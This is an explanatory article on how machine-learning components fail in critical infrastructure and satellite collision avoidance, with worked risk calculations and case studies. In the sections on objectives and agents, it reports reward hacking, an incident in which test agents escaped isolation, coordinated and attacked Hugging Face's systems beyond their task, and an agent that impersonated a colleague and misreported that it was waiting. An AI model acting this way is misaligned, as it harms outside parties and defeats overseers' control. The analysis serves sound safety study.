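# Machine learning in critical infrastructure and space operations: unrecoverable failures, human oversight and assurance

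## What makes a failure unrecoverable

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the eleven sectors named in European law: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Space operations (launching spacecraft, tracking objects in orbit and commanding satellites from the ground) therefore count as critical infrastructure.

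Many of these services depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A fault in OT can therefore have physical effects, such as opening a valve or turning a satellite's solar panels away from the Sun.

Much of the automation in OT follows written rules. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives ladder logic as an example. Ladder logic is a programming notation that looks like a diagram of electrical relays, and a typical rule might close the inlet valve when a tank passes a set level. An engineer can read that rule, dispute it and change it. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from fitting to data or to a reward,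 rather than from explicit rules. For example, a model trained on years of pump vibration records may output the chance that a bearing is about to fail, but nobody chose the patterns that raise or lower its estimate.

CISA's guidance separates machine learning from traditional statistical modelling, such as regression, but a regression counts as learned under the definition above because it also takes its coefficients from data. An engineer can usually read those few coefficients, but can seldom read the many parameters of a large neural network. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, are also learned components.

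### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe an industrial site using the Purdue model, which groups equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. CISA used it to sort applications of AI in critical infrastructure. Its table mixes established and potential uses and gives no counts, so it shows where AI can be used but not how many operators use it there.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
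|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices in contact with the physical process | Mainly a source of data for training predictive models or identifying large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units that regulate a process or production line automatically | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
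| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that manage production, and databases of past process data | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for corporate processes and decisions | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and office data, including threat detection |

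Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data that the site has exported from its control network. Level alone is a poor guide to danger because the harm depends on how a model's output is used.

Forecasting estimates a future quantity, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity, and a wrong forecast does damage only through a decision based on it. Anomaly detection compares present readings with a learned model of normal operation. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault, and the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. CISA gives a fictional plan for a model that predicts generator failures thirty days ahead, and the only risk in the plan is that staff might replace equipment too early. The opposite error, classifying a failing generator as healthy, is the one that may be hard to undo.

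An advisory system recommends an action, which a person accepts or rejects. Under direct control, the system's output moves the equipment. Some jobs require direct control. Sharma and Pursiainen mention balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where a human is too slow to take part. The categories describe how a model is used more than the model itself. A frequency forecast on a dispatcher's screen is information, but the same forecast becomes part of direct control once a utility lets it set a generator's output automatically.

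Failures in orbit also range in severity. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that operators have already placed AI aboard satellites for cloud detection, telemetry analysis, link optimisation and autonomous planning. One European satellite, Φ-sat-1, filtered out cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth. If such a filter discards a good picture, scientists lose only that picture, but they could lose the satellite if a planning system mismanages its battery.

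### Four tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition CISA adopts, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is any such condition, for example pressure in a pipe above what the pipe can bear. A wrong number inside a model leads to a hazard only when it puts the physical system into a dangerous condition or leaves it there.

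A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without serious harm. For a train, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent until it lands. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the work that produces this confidence. The stated use matters because evidence that is enough for a model that schedules generator maintenance may be far too little for one that can shut the generator down.

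A failure is unrecoverable when nobody can restore the system to acceptable operation, or undo the harm, soon enough to matter. Four tests help identify such failures in advance.

1. How quickly does the harm become irreversible, compared with the time that people or protective equipment need to notice and act?
2. Does a safe state exist, and can the system still reach it after the fault?
3. Can anyone get to the system, physically or by radio, and repair it?
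4. Does the damage stay where it began, or does it spread to other systems and other people?

The results of these tests depend mostly on the physical system and its surroundings, so they can change even when the software doesn't. None of them depends on whether the faulty part was learned or rule-based. Access, for example, requires people who still know how to run the plant by hand. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure and leave fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

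### Four failures compared

Pendleton et al. also give the mildest case, in which a bank's model raises an unneeded fraud alert. The customer has hours or days to complain. Blocking the payment holds the money where it is, which is close to a safe state, and a clerk can lift the block. The trouble normally ends with one account. Banking is still on the European list of critical sectors, so being in a critical sector is a poor guide to how bad a particular error will be. The verdict also depends on the particular failure, even when the model is the same. If this model blocked every card in a country on one morning, the trouble would extend far beyond one account, and the answer to the fourth test would be different.

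A regional blackout is harder to classify. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal went down completely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European transmission operators, attributes the event to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and cascading disconnections of generators. It lists no machine-learning component among the causes. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, which left operators very little time to diagnose it.

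The grid itself did fairly well on the other tests. A dead network is stable in that equipment carrying no current can be left until engineers get to it. Engineers could reach the equipment, and a neighbouring grid still had power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, re-energised its first substation through the connection with France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. By 04:00 the next morning it had power at every transmission substation, and by 07:00 it was meeting 99.95% of demand. The electrical disturbance hardly spread beyond the peninsula. A small area of south-western France had a very short interruption, and there was no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

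The people who depended on the grid had no such safe state. A preprint, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, counts eight reported deaths and estimates about 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over the two days after the blackout, particularly among women aged 85 and over. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300, and the analysis found no clear excess in Portugal. Excess mortality is a statistical comparison and cannot show what killed any one person. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the deaths occurred after much of the supply had returned. Restoring power also does not repair damaged equipment, so a utility must replace a transformer that burns out in a surge.

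A grid can recover from a blackout that killed people, but the deaths are unrecoverable, so a claim that a system "recovered" means little unless it is clear whether it refers to the grid or to the harm to people. Blackouts also affect other infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs through which failures escalate. The data centres that run AI models also need power and water, so a blackout may stop a model meant to help with restoration.

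Distance makes repair much harder. Lunar Trailblazer, a small $72 million probe built to map water on the Moon (NPR, 2026), launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists only faults in conventional, rule-based automation or its settings. Engineers had set the threshold for detecting excess voltage too low, so the onboard software repeatedly reacted to an overvoltage that had not occurred. A bug then kept one command sequence running when the fault response should have stopped it, and the conflicting commands led the main computer to reboot. Safe mode, the reduced state in which a spacecraft is supposed to face its solar panels to the Sun until engineers can intervene, relied on a hard-coded value with the wrong sign and pointed the panels away from the Sun.

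The probe's intended safe state was therefore harmful in flight, which is why the second test is whether the system can actually reach safety after the fault. The board judged that controllers could have recovered from any single anomaly given enough time, but not from the combination. The failure happened even though the rules were readable. A power specialist had corrected the voltage value during development, but the correction never reached the flight software.

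The probe's drift limited the time available to recover it. JPL's *NASA’s Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025) explains that without two-way contact the team could not fire the thrusters to keep the craft on course. Recovery still seemed possible for some months because, as the craft drifted beyond the Moon, its panels might have caught enough sunlight to charge the batteries and turn on the radio. Eventually it was so far away that its signals would have been too weak to use, and NASA ended the mission on 31 July.

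Spacecraft can sometimes be recovered after losing power and attitude control (control over which way they point). In June 1998 the solar observatory SOHO, a joint European and American mission, went out of control within minutes. ASK Magazine's *The Million-Mile Rescue* (2013) attributes this partly to a decision to shut down a gyroscope that the team believed faulty and rely on one that was inactive. SOHO lost power, communications and telemetry. The team turned it back towards the Sun on 16 September, and ESA quotes the head of the recovery team as saying they had never been quite sure they could do so. According to the SOHO project, the spacecraft returned to normal operations in mid-November with all twelve instruments working.

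The two spacecraft would have been hard to tell apart in their first week of silence. Satellite hardware normally can't be repaired after launch, as Li and colleagues observe, so recovery depended on whether power returned while commands could still reach the craft. In such cases, calling a failure "unrecoverable" is partly a forecast, and engineers may learn only months later whether it was right.

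A collision in orbit is more clearly unrecoverable. Two satellites that collide at several kilometres per second break up instantly, and no command can put the pieces into a safe state. No existing crew or service could collect the small fragments. They stay in orbit and can hit satellites whose owners had no part in the original mistake, which may create more debris. Air drag eventually brings down fragments in low orbits, but those higher up can remain for decades or longer. A collision does badly on all four tests, and the spread of damage matters most here, because even a large insurance payment to the two owners would not remove the hazard to everyone else.

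### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers commonly report a model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. An error that loses a spacecraft lowers accuracy by the same amount as one that discards a photograph. CISA uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, and accuracy leaves out the magnitude.

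Suppose a learned component aboard a satellite makes a minor error in one decision out of a hundred, at a cost of $100 in lost operating time. In one decision out of a million it makes an error that destroys the mission. The error rates and the $100 are invented for the purpose of illustration; the price of the mission is Lunar Trailblazer's $72 million. The expected loss per decision is the sum of each probability multiplied by its cost:

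0.01 × $100 + 0.000001 × $72,000,000 = $1 + $72 = $73

The severe error accounts for about one in ten thousand of the component's mistakes but nearly 99% of its expected loss. Halving the minor errors would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and reduce the expected loss by fifty cents. Halving the severe errors would reduce the loss to $37 but raise accuracy by only 0.00005 percentage points, too little to show in any ordinary report of results.

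Choosing the more accurate of two models can increase the expected loss. Suppose a second model makes minor errors once in a thousand decisions and severe ones three times in a million. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but its expected loss is $0.10 + $216, or about $216 per decision, almost three times that of the less accurate model.

Expected loss has a weakness of its own when the failure is unrecoverable. An average is a sensible guide for an organization that makes many decisions and can absorb the losses from bad ones, as a bank does with fraud alerts. The owner of a single satellite can't continue after the first severe error. A component that decides once a minute makes a million decisions in just under two years. If it averages one severe error per million decisions and the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of making none in that time. The $72 million also covers only the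 owner's loss. If the error caused a collision, a full account would include the cost to every operator whose satellites cross the path of the fragments.

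## How learned components fail without warning

A worn bearing usually gets noisy or hot before it seizes. A learned component may give no such sign because its output has the same form whether it is right or wrong. A wrong demand forecast is still a number of megawatts, and a fault detector that misses a fault still returns a probability. Operators may not discover the error until it affects the physical system.

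### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The states that matter most for safety are often the rarest in the records. Well-run plants have few serious faults to learn from. The Sun's activity peaks about once every eleven years, so five years of satellite data may contain no solar maximum. CISA lists difficulty capturing safety-related edge cases as one of the data problems at industrial sites.

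Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, nearly all of which comes from ordinary days. In rare conditions, the model extrapolates from the patterns that fit those days. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that a system in truly new conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically, but they give no data on how often this happens.

Electricity demand in the eastern United States went far outside its usual range in December 2022. The 2023 report *Winter Storm Elliott* by PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of thirteen states, gives a projected peak of about 127,000 megawatts (MW) for 23 December and an actual peak of 136,010 MW, about 7% higher. It also reports that demand early the next morning, normally a low point, was about 40,000 MW above the next-highest such low in a decade. In slides on the storm, PJM (2023) described the weekend's load as an extreme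 outlier in size and timing. Any model fitted to the previous ten years, learned or not, would have had no similar holiday weekend to draw on. PJM's account does not identify the type of forecasting model, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of a machine-learning failure.

Average error, like average accuracy, hides a single bad day. Errors of 2% on 364 days and 7% on one day average 2.01%. Grid operators typically use this kind of average. Silverstein, a critic quoted by S&P Global, objects that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

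Weather forecasting offers better evidence on learned models specifically. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three such models with the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on the models' ability to extrapolate.

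In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading. Each of the three models gave a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 36 °C or 44 °C, with equal chances, and the local record is 42 °C. A forecast of 40 °C has the smallest expected squared error (16, against 32 for a forecast of 44 °C). But it is below the record, which has an even chance of being broken, and it will be four degrees too low if the high reaches 44 °C. A researcher who examines only the record days will find a serious underestimate even if the model has made the best possible use of its data.

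Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four learned systems that each produce many forecasts for the same day, so the share of forecasts that break the record can serve as a probability. Over land in 2022, these systems beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time and threshold. For wind, their advantage shrank at longer lead times and when records were broken by larger margins. A system could also score better and still give records too much or too little probability overall. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports similar results for record heat, but they do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Comparisons also differ in their data, metrics and definitions of an extreme, a problem that *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines.

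Distribution shift is a good reason to test a model separately on rare states, but it doesn't show that a conventional alternative would do better on them. Weather may also be a favourable case for machine learning, because the weather models learned from about forty years of data covering the whole planet, whereas a single water plant may have no record of the fault its operators fear most.

### When confidence misleads

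Many models attach a probability to each output. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the pumps it rates as 99% likely to be healthy, 99% are healthy. Because calibration is measured across the whole group of cases, a calibrated model's probabilities can still be far off for a small part of the group.

Suppose a model rates a pump as healthy with 99% confidence on each of 10,000 days. It is wrong on 60 of the 9,900 ordinary days and on 40 of the 100 storm days. Its overall error rate is 1%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong on 40% of storm days. In a 30-day month with ten storm days, it will make about four errors, while 99% confidence implies 0.3, because storm days are far more frequent in that month than in the original 10,000 days.

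Confidence can even rise as an input becomes less familiar. Take a simple learned model that estimates the chance of bearing failure from vibration, v, in millimetres per second:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(v − 3)))

Suppose the training data came only from running pumps, with readings between 1 and 5. If the sensor breaks and reads 0, the formula gives a 0.25% chance of failure, or 99.75% confidence that the bearing is healthy. This confidence is higher than for any pump in the training data, because the formula uses only the reading's distance from the dividing line at 3, not how unusual the reading is. Large neural networks can do the same, which is one reason engineers add separate monitors for unfamiliar inputs. The equivalent mistake in satellite tracking is to understate the uncertainty in a predicted position.

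### Drift

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy. CISA attributes it to new data that the training set did not represent and to changes in production processes. For example, when a sensor ages or a utility changes its maintenance procedure, a model fitted to the old plant gets slightly worse each month, usually with no clear point of failure. CISA warns that drift can reduce safety and availability but cites no incident in which it caused harm.

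Operators are slow to notice drift because they need the true outcome to judge a prediction. If a model predicts generator failures thirty days ahead, operators must wait thirty days to check its first prediction, and generators fail so seldom that a decline in accuracy may take years to show. Maintenance also removes evidence, because staff who replace every bearing the model flags never learn which ones would have lasted.

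Regular retraining can make this worse. Suppose an anomaly detector is retrained each month to raise an alarm when vibration exceeds the previous month's average by 10%. A bearing whose vibration grows by 3% a month never triggers the alarm, even though the vibration doubles in two years. A baseline fixed when the bearing was new would catch this fault, but it would also cause false alarms after legitimate changes to the plant.

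The environment can also drift. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research finding that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. A demand model fitted to past summers will therefore meet record heat more often than one would expect from its training data, even if the grid itself does not change.

### The wrong objective

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The reward stands in for what the operator wants, and training gives no weight to anything the designers leave out of it.

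Consider a controller that decides how much spare generating capacity to keep running on an island grid in case a power station fails. Each megawatt of spare capacity costs $20 an hour. If the designers ask only for low cost, the hourly reward for keeping r megawatts is

R(r) = −20r

and the best choice is r = 0. The controller learns to run with no safety margin because the reward gives it no reason to keep one. On most days this looks like a success, since every customer has power and the bill has fallen.

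The designers could add a penalty, L, for a blackout:

R(r) = −20r − L × B(r)

Here B(r) is 1 if a sudden loss of generation exceeds r, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grid loses 50 MW once every 1,000 hours and 100 MW once every 100,000 hours (about eleven years). The expected cost per hour then depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

| Spare capacity | Expected hourly cost if L = $5 million | Expected hourly cost if L = $500 million |
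|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | $5,050 | $505,000 |
| 50 MW | $1,050 | $6,000 |
| 100 MW | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With a $5 million penalty, the cheapest policy is to keep 50 MW of reserve and accept a blackout about once in eleven years. If a blackout actually causes $500 million of harm, that policy is a serious mistake. Raising the penalty helps only if the training data include the large loss, and three years of data have about a 77% chance of containing none. If they contain none, 50 MW looks perfectly safe however large the penalty, and the controller keeps no more reserve than it needs to cover the largest loss on record. A fixed minimum reserve, set outside the reward, would not depend on the penalty or the length of the record, though engineers would still have to choose the right minimum.

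OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post about the agent incident described below, describes a related behaviour called reward hacking, in which a system completes a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. More recently, an agent that had to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. Both examples come from software, so they are evidence that reward hacking occurs but don't indicate how often it affects industrial controllers.

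### Agents that exceed their scope

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. Its authorised scope is the set of actions and systems its operator has allowed. An agent can exceed that scope without an outside attacker if a forbidden action offers a way to complete the task. The usual symptom is activity on a system unrelated to the task, though the final output may still look normal.

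In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend this and attributes it to the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after producing reasoning that described it as outside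 their task. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the tests were scored. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Monitoring had flagged earlier activity in late June, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the logs, so its account is incomplete.

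The targets in this incident were computers, not physical control systems, and the models ran without protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate a failure rate for an agent in a power station. It also has little relevance to a small fixed model that predicts bearing wear, because such a model has no tools for acting outside its task.

The incident involved an impossible task, an agent that kept trying, and a shared service that connected supposedly separate systems. These conditions could occur elsewhere, however. A utility might ask an agent on its business network to clear a backlog of maintenance orders, some of which require access that the agent lacks. Since some of OpenAI's agents continued after identifying an action as out of scope, a written instruction would be weak protection, and the utility would depend on the limits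 set by the agent's credentials and network connections. Physical effects would also be harder to reverse than a stolen password, which staff can cancel, and some, such as the release of water through a dam, can't be reversed.

Agents also fail through small errors that persist. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that errors were often far from independent. In 74 of the runs, agents kept the mistaken information and reused it. In the 88 runs where they measured the error's position, it typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible only after about another two-thirds of the run.

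An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually, the system changed its next action but kept the false assumption. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions and would have recurred.

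Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their percentages cannot show how often agents fail. A language model annotated the failures, and no human has yet systematically checked its work. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed test environments, with no harm to outside systems. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an operator could rely on restarting a misbehaving agent to get a different outcome.

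### Common-mode failure

Infrastructure operators keep spare equipment to protect against single failures, but this works only if the spares don't fail for the same reason. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Installing the same model at every site, or sending every site the same update, creates this risk. An operator who gets the same wrong answer from several units may take it as confirmation.

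Suppose ten units each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a storm.

| | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed units | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.001^10, or 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both fleets have the same average number of failures, and the correlated fleet gets through more storms without a failure. But the correlated fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all ten units, which is practically impossible if the units fail independently.

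Real fleets lie between these extremes. If only 1% of each unit's failure chance comes from a cause that affects all ten, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. That is around 10^25 times the chance for independent units, but still far too small for ordinary testing to measure. Making each unit more reliable will barely reduce it unless the shared cause also becomes less likely. Operators can limit the risk from an update by installing it at one site first, although a fault that appears only in storms may go unnoticed until every site has the new version.

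Winter Storm Elliott caused a common-mode failure among conventional power plants. PJM entered 23 December with more than 30,000 MW of planned reserves, over three times the error in its demand forecast, and had allowed for the usual number of cold-weather breakdowns. By the next morning's peak, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. The cold disabled generators and cut their fuel supply. PJM had assumed that frozen wells would reduce regional gas production by two to three billion cubic feet a day, but the actual loss was closer to ten. The generation shortage then kept operators from refilling pumped-storage reservoirs overnight, which reduced capacity further. PJM had little or no notice of 92% of the generator failures. It kept its own customers supplied but could not help two neighbouring utilities that were already cutting power to theirs.

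Learned components can also share a less visible cause of failure, their training data. The four learned weather systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were all trained on ERA5, a single reconstruction of past weather. A utility might use two of them to check each other because their designs differ, but if ERA5 misrepresents a certain kind of storm, both could be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. How much weaker is unknown, because the test did not measure how closely the systems' errors coincide.

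## Satellite tracking and collision avoidance

Satellite operators avoid collisions by acting on forecasts, usually hours or days ahead. These forecasts come from space situational awareness (SSA), the work of detecting, tracking and predicting the motion of objects in orbit. SSA starts with a radar echo and ends with a collision probability, through a series of estimates that each depend on the one before. A machine learning model can be used at almost any step, and if its output is wrong, the number passed to the next step usually still looks normal.

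### From observation to orbit

Ground-based radars and telescopes supply most of the observations. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) explains that the US Space Surveillance Network uses such data to maintain a catalogue of objects, and typically searches it for conjunctions (predicted close approaches between two objects).

Before software can use an observation to improve an orbit estimate, it has to match the observation to an object. Researchers have proposed neural networks for this, including some that recognise a type of satellite from how its brightness changes as it turns. A wrong match can make two estimates worse, because one is updated with another object's position and the other misses an update.

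The software then fits an orbit to the observations and projects it forward. In low orbit, drag from the thin upper atmosphere is often the hardest force to predict because the atmosphere expands when the Sun is active. Several research groups have trained models to estimate its density. Small errors matter here because they build up. If the assumed deceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the predicted position along a nearly circular orbit is wrong after time t by about

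Δs = (3/2) × a × t²

An error of 10⁻⁸ metres per second squared in the estimated drag acceleration, a figure chosen for illustration, shifts a satellite's predicted position by about 1 km after three days. An atmospheric density model that worked well in quiet conditions but badly in a solar storm would cause a common-mode failure, because the predicted positions of thousands of objects would be wrong on the same day.

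Satellites also change orbit on purpose. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) suggest that machine learning could give early warning of unexpected manoeuvres. If a detector misses a manoeuvre, the catalogue keeps predicting an orbit the satellite has left. A false detection can cause the software to discard good older observations.

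These uses are best treated as proposals, because ESA staff and SpaceX mention no machine-learned component at any of these steps in the accounts of their own collision avoidance discussed below.

### Covariance and collision probability

A predicted position is of little use without its covariance, which describes mathematically how uncertain the position and velocity are. The position uncertainty can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the predicted point, usually longest in the direction of travel. The survey *Space AI* (2025) suggests using learned models to estimate how prediction errors vary with altitude, solar activity and manoeuvring, and using those estimates to refine the stated uncertainty.

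Engineers have good reason to want better covariances. SpaceX (2026), which runs the Starlink satellite network, complained to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that some operators publish "overly optimistic covariances", although it did not attribute them to machine learning. In *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026) found that changing individual inputs to an orbit calculation by 1% changed the covariance by about 30% to 68%. However, 1% of a position coordinate can be tens of kilometres, far more than a normal tracking error, so the test does not show how wrong covariances usually are.

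When screening finds a close approach, the satellite's operator receives a conjunction data message, a standard file that gives the time of closest approach and both objects' positions, velocities and covariances. Uriot, Abay and colleagues (2020), in *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge*, report that ESA typically receives about three messages a day for a week before each approach, and that the uncertainty shrinks as the approach nears.

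Analysts use the message to calculate the collision probability (Pc), the estimated chance that the conjunction ends in a collision. They project the uncertainty onto a plane perpendicular to the objects' relative velocity. The objects collide if their centres pass within a distance R, the sum of their radii, so Pc is the share of a two-dimensional normal distribution that falls inside a disc of radius R:

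Pc = 1/(2πσxσy) × ∬ exp(−½[((x − xm)/σx)² + ((y − ym)/σy)²]) dx dy, over x² + y² ≤ R²

Here xm and ym are the two components of the predicted miss distance, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the relative position.

The integral has a simple approximation when the uncertainty is the same in both directions (σx = σy = σ) and the objects are small. If R is much smaller than σ, and R times the miss distance d is much smaller than σ², the distribution is nearly constant across the disc. Its height there is exp(−d²/(2σ²))/(2πσ²). Multiplying by the disc's area, πR², gives

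Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

Suppose R is 10 m and the predicted miss distance is 500 m. The table compares the collision probability at three levels of uncertainty with two manoeuvre thresholds, the 10⁻⁴ that many operators use and SpaceX's 3 × 10⁻⁷.

| Stated uncertainty, σ | Pc | Above 10⁻⁴? | Above 3 × 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | No | No |
| 354 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | Yes |
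| 5 km | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | No | Yes |

The first row shows the danger of underestimating uncertainty. If the true uncertainty is 354 m but a model estimates it at 100 m, the calculated Pc is almost 8,000 times too low. Neither threshold would trigger a manoeuvre, and the message would appear to show a well-tracked object with a low risk of collision.

Poor data can hide the same approach for a different reason. At σ = 5 km, the other object could be almost anywhere within several kilometres, so the chance that it is in any particular 10-metre circle is small, an effect analysts call dilution. The low probability is calculated correctly from poor data, but it does not show that the objects will pass at a safe distance. Better tracking might move the predicted miss distance to 3 km and end the concern, or it might confirm 500 m and raise Pc by a factor of more than 70.

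For a fixed miss distance d, the collision probability Pc peaks when the position uncertainty σ equals d/√2, which is 354 m for a 500 m miss. ESA's data include a maximum Pc of this kind, which analysts find by scaling the covariance up or down. Lowering the manoeuvre threshold also helps, but it protects much more against poor data, which make σ large, than against overconfidence, which makes σ too small. At a miss distance of 500 m, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ triggers a manoeuvre only if σ is between about 240 m and 590 m. A threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ widens that range to between about 115 m and 13 km.

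### Predicting the next warning

Most conjunctions that first look dangerous turn out to be harmless as new observations arrive. If operators could predict the final probability of collision (Pc) two days early, they could save fuel and avoid needless interruptions. Early warning is especially useful for satellites with electric engines, which take longer to move out of the way because their thrust is weak.

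In October 2019, ESA released data on 15,321 events from 2015 to 2019 and ran a public competition to see whether machine learning could predict collision risk. Teams saw only messages from at least two days before the closest approach and had to predict the probability of collision (Pc) in the last message. Only 30 events had a final Pc of 10⁻⁴ or more. The organisers defined high risk as 10⁻⁶ or more, which gave 515 cases. The test set contained 150 high-risk events and 2,017 others.

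The score, for which lower was better, was

L = MSE / F₂, where F₂ = 5pq/(4p + q)

MSE is the mean squared error in the base-10 logarithm of Pc, measured only on high-risk events. Precision, p, is the share of high-risk predictions that were correct, and recall, q, is the share of high-risk events that the model found. F₂ weights recall more heavily than precision because a missed collision is worse than a false alarm.

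The benchmark, a naive forecast that repeated the latest available Pc, scored 0.694. The winning team scored 0.556, about 20% lower. But its F₂ was 0.733, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 0.739, so the gain came entirely from predicting the size of high risks more closely. The best F₂ among the top ten teams was 0.765.

The winning method was also weak evidence for the value of machine learning. The team's automated learning systems had scored between 0.83 and 1.0, so it switched to thresholds set by hand. These moved many borderline events into the high-risk class, which helped because the test set had an unusually large share of such events. Uriot and colleagues later tried the method on 505 random splits of the data. Its average F₂ fell to 0.516, while the naive forecast averaged 0.600 on the same splits. A standard machine-learning method based on decision trees averaged 0.607,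 about 1.3% better than the naive forecast. The gain was small but statistically significant, which suggests that the model had learned something general.

All ten leading teams missed the same 11 high-risk events. In these events, the estimated collision probability (Pc) jumped from very low to high near the end, with no visible earlier trend. The underlying measurements were generally more uncertain than in other events. Uriot and colleagues suggest that models should predict a range of possible risks instead of one value.

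The data also limited what any model could learn. ESA left out events that had already required an avoidance manoeuvre, so the cases that worried its staff most were under-represented. The competition also treated the last calculated Pc as the correct answer, rather than whether the objects collided. If the covariance in the last message understated the uncertainty, a perfect prediction would have reproduced the resulting error in Pc.

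In September 2026, Tok and colleagues used a neural network to predict the collision probability in the next message for an event. They trained and tested it on 1,075 real events, again defining high risk as a probability of 10⁻⁶ or more. Of the 133 test events, 16 were high risk. The network identified 13 of these and raised five false alarms. Its F₂ score of 0.79 is higher than the leading scores in ESA's competition, but the events and the prediction task were different. The results also include no naive forecast for comparison. Because the test included only 16 high-risk events, the 95% confidence interval for the network's detection rate is wide, from about 54% to 96%.

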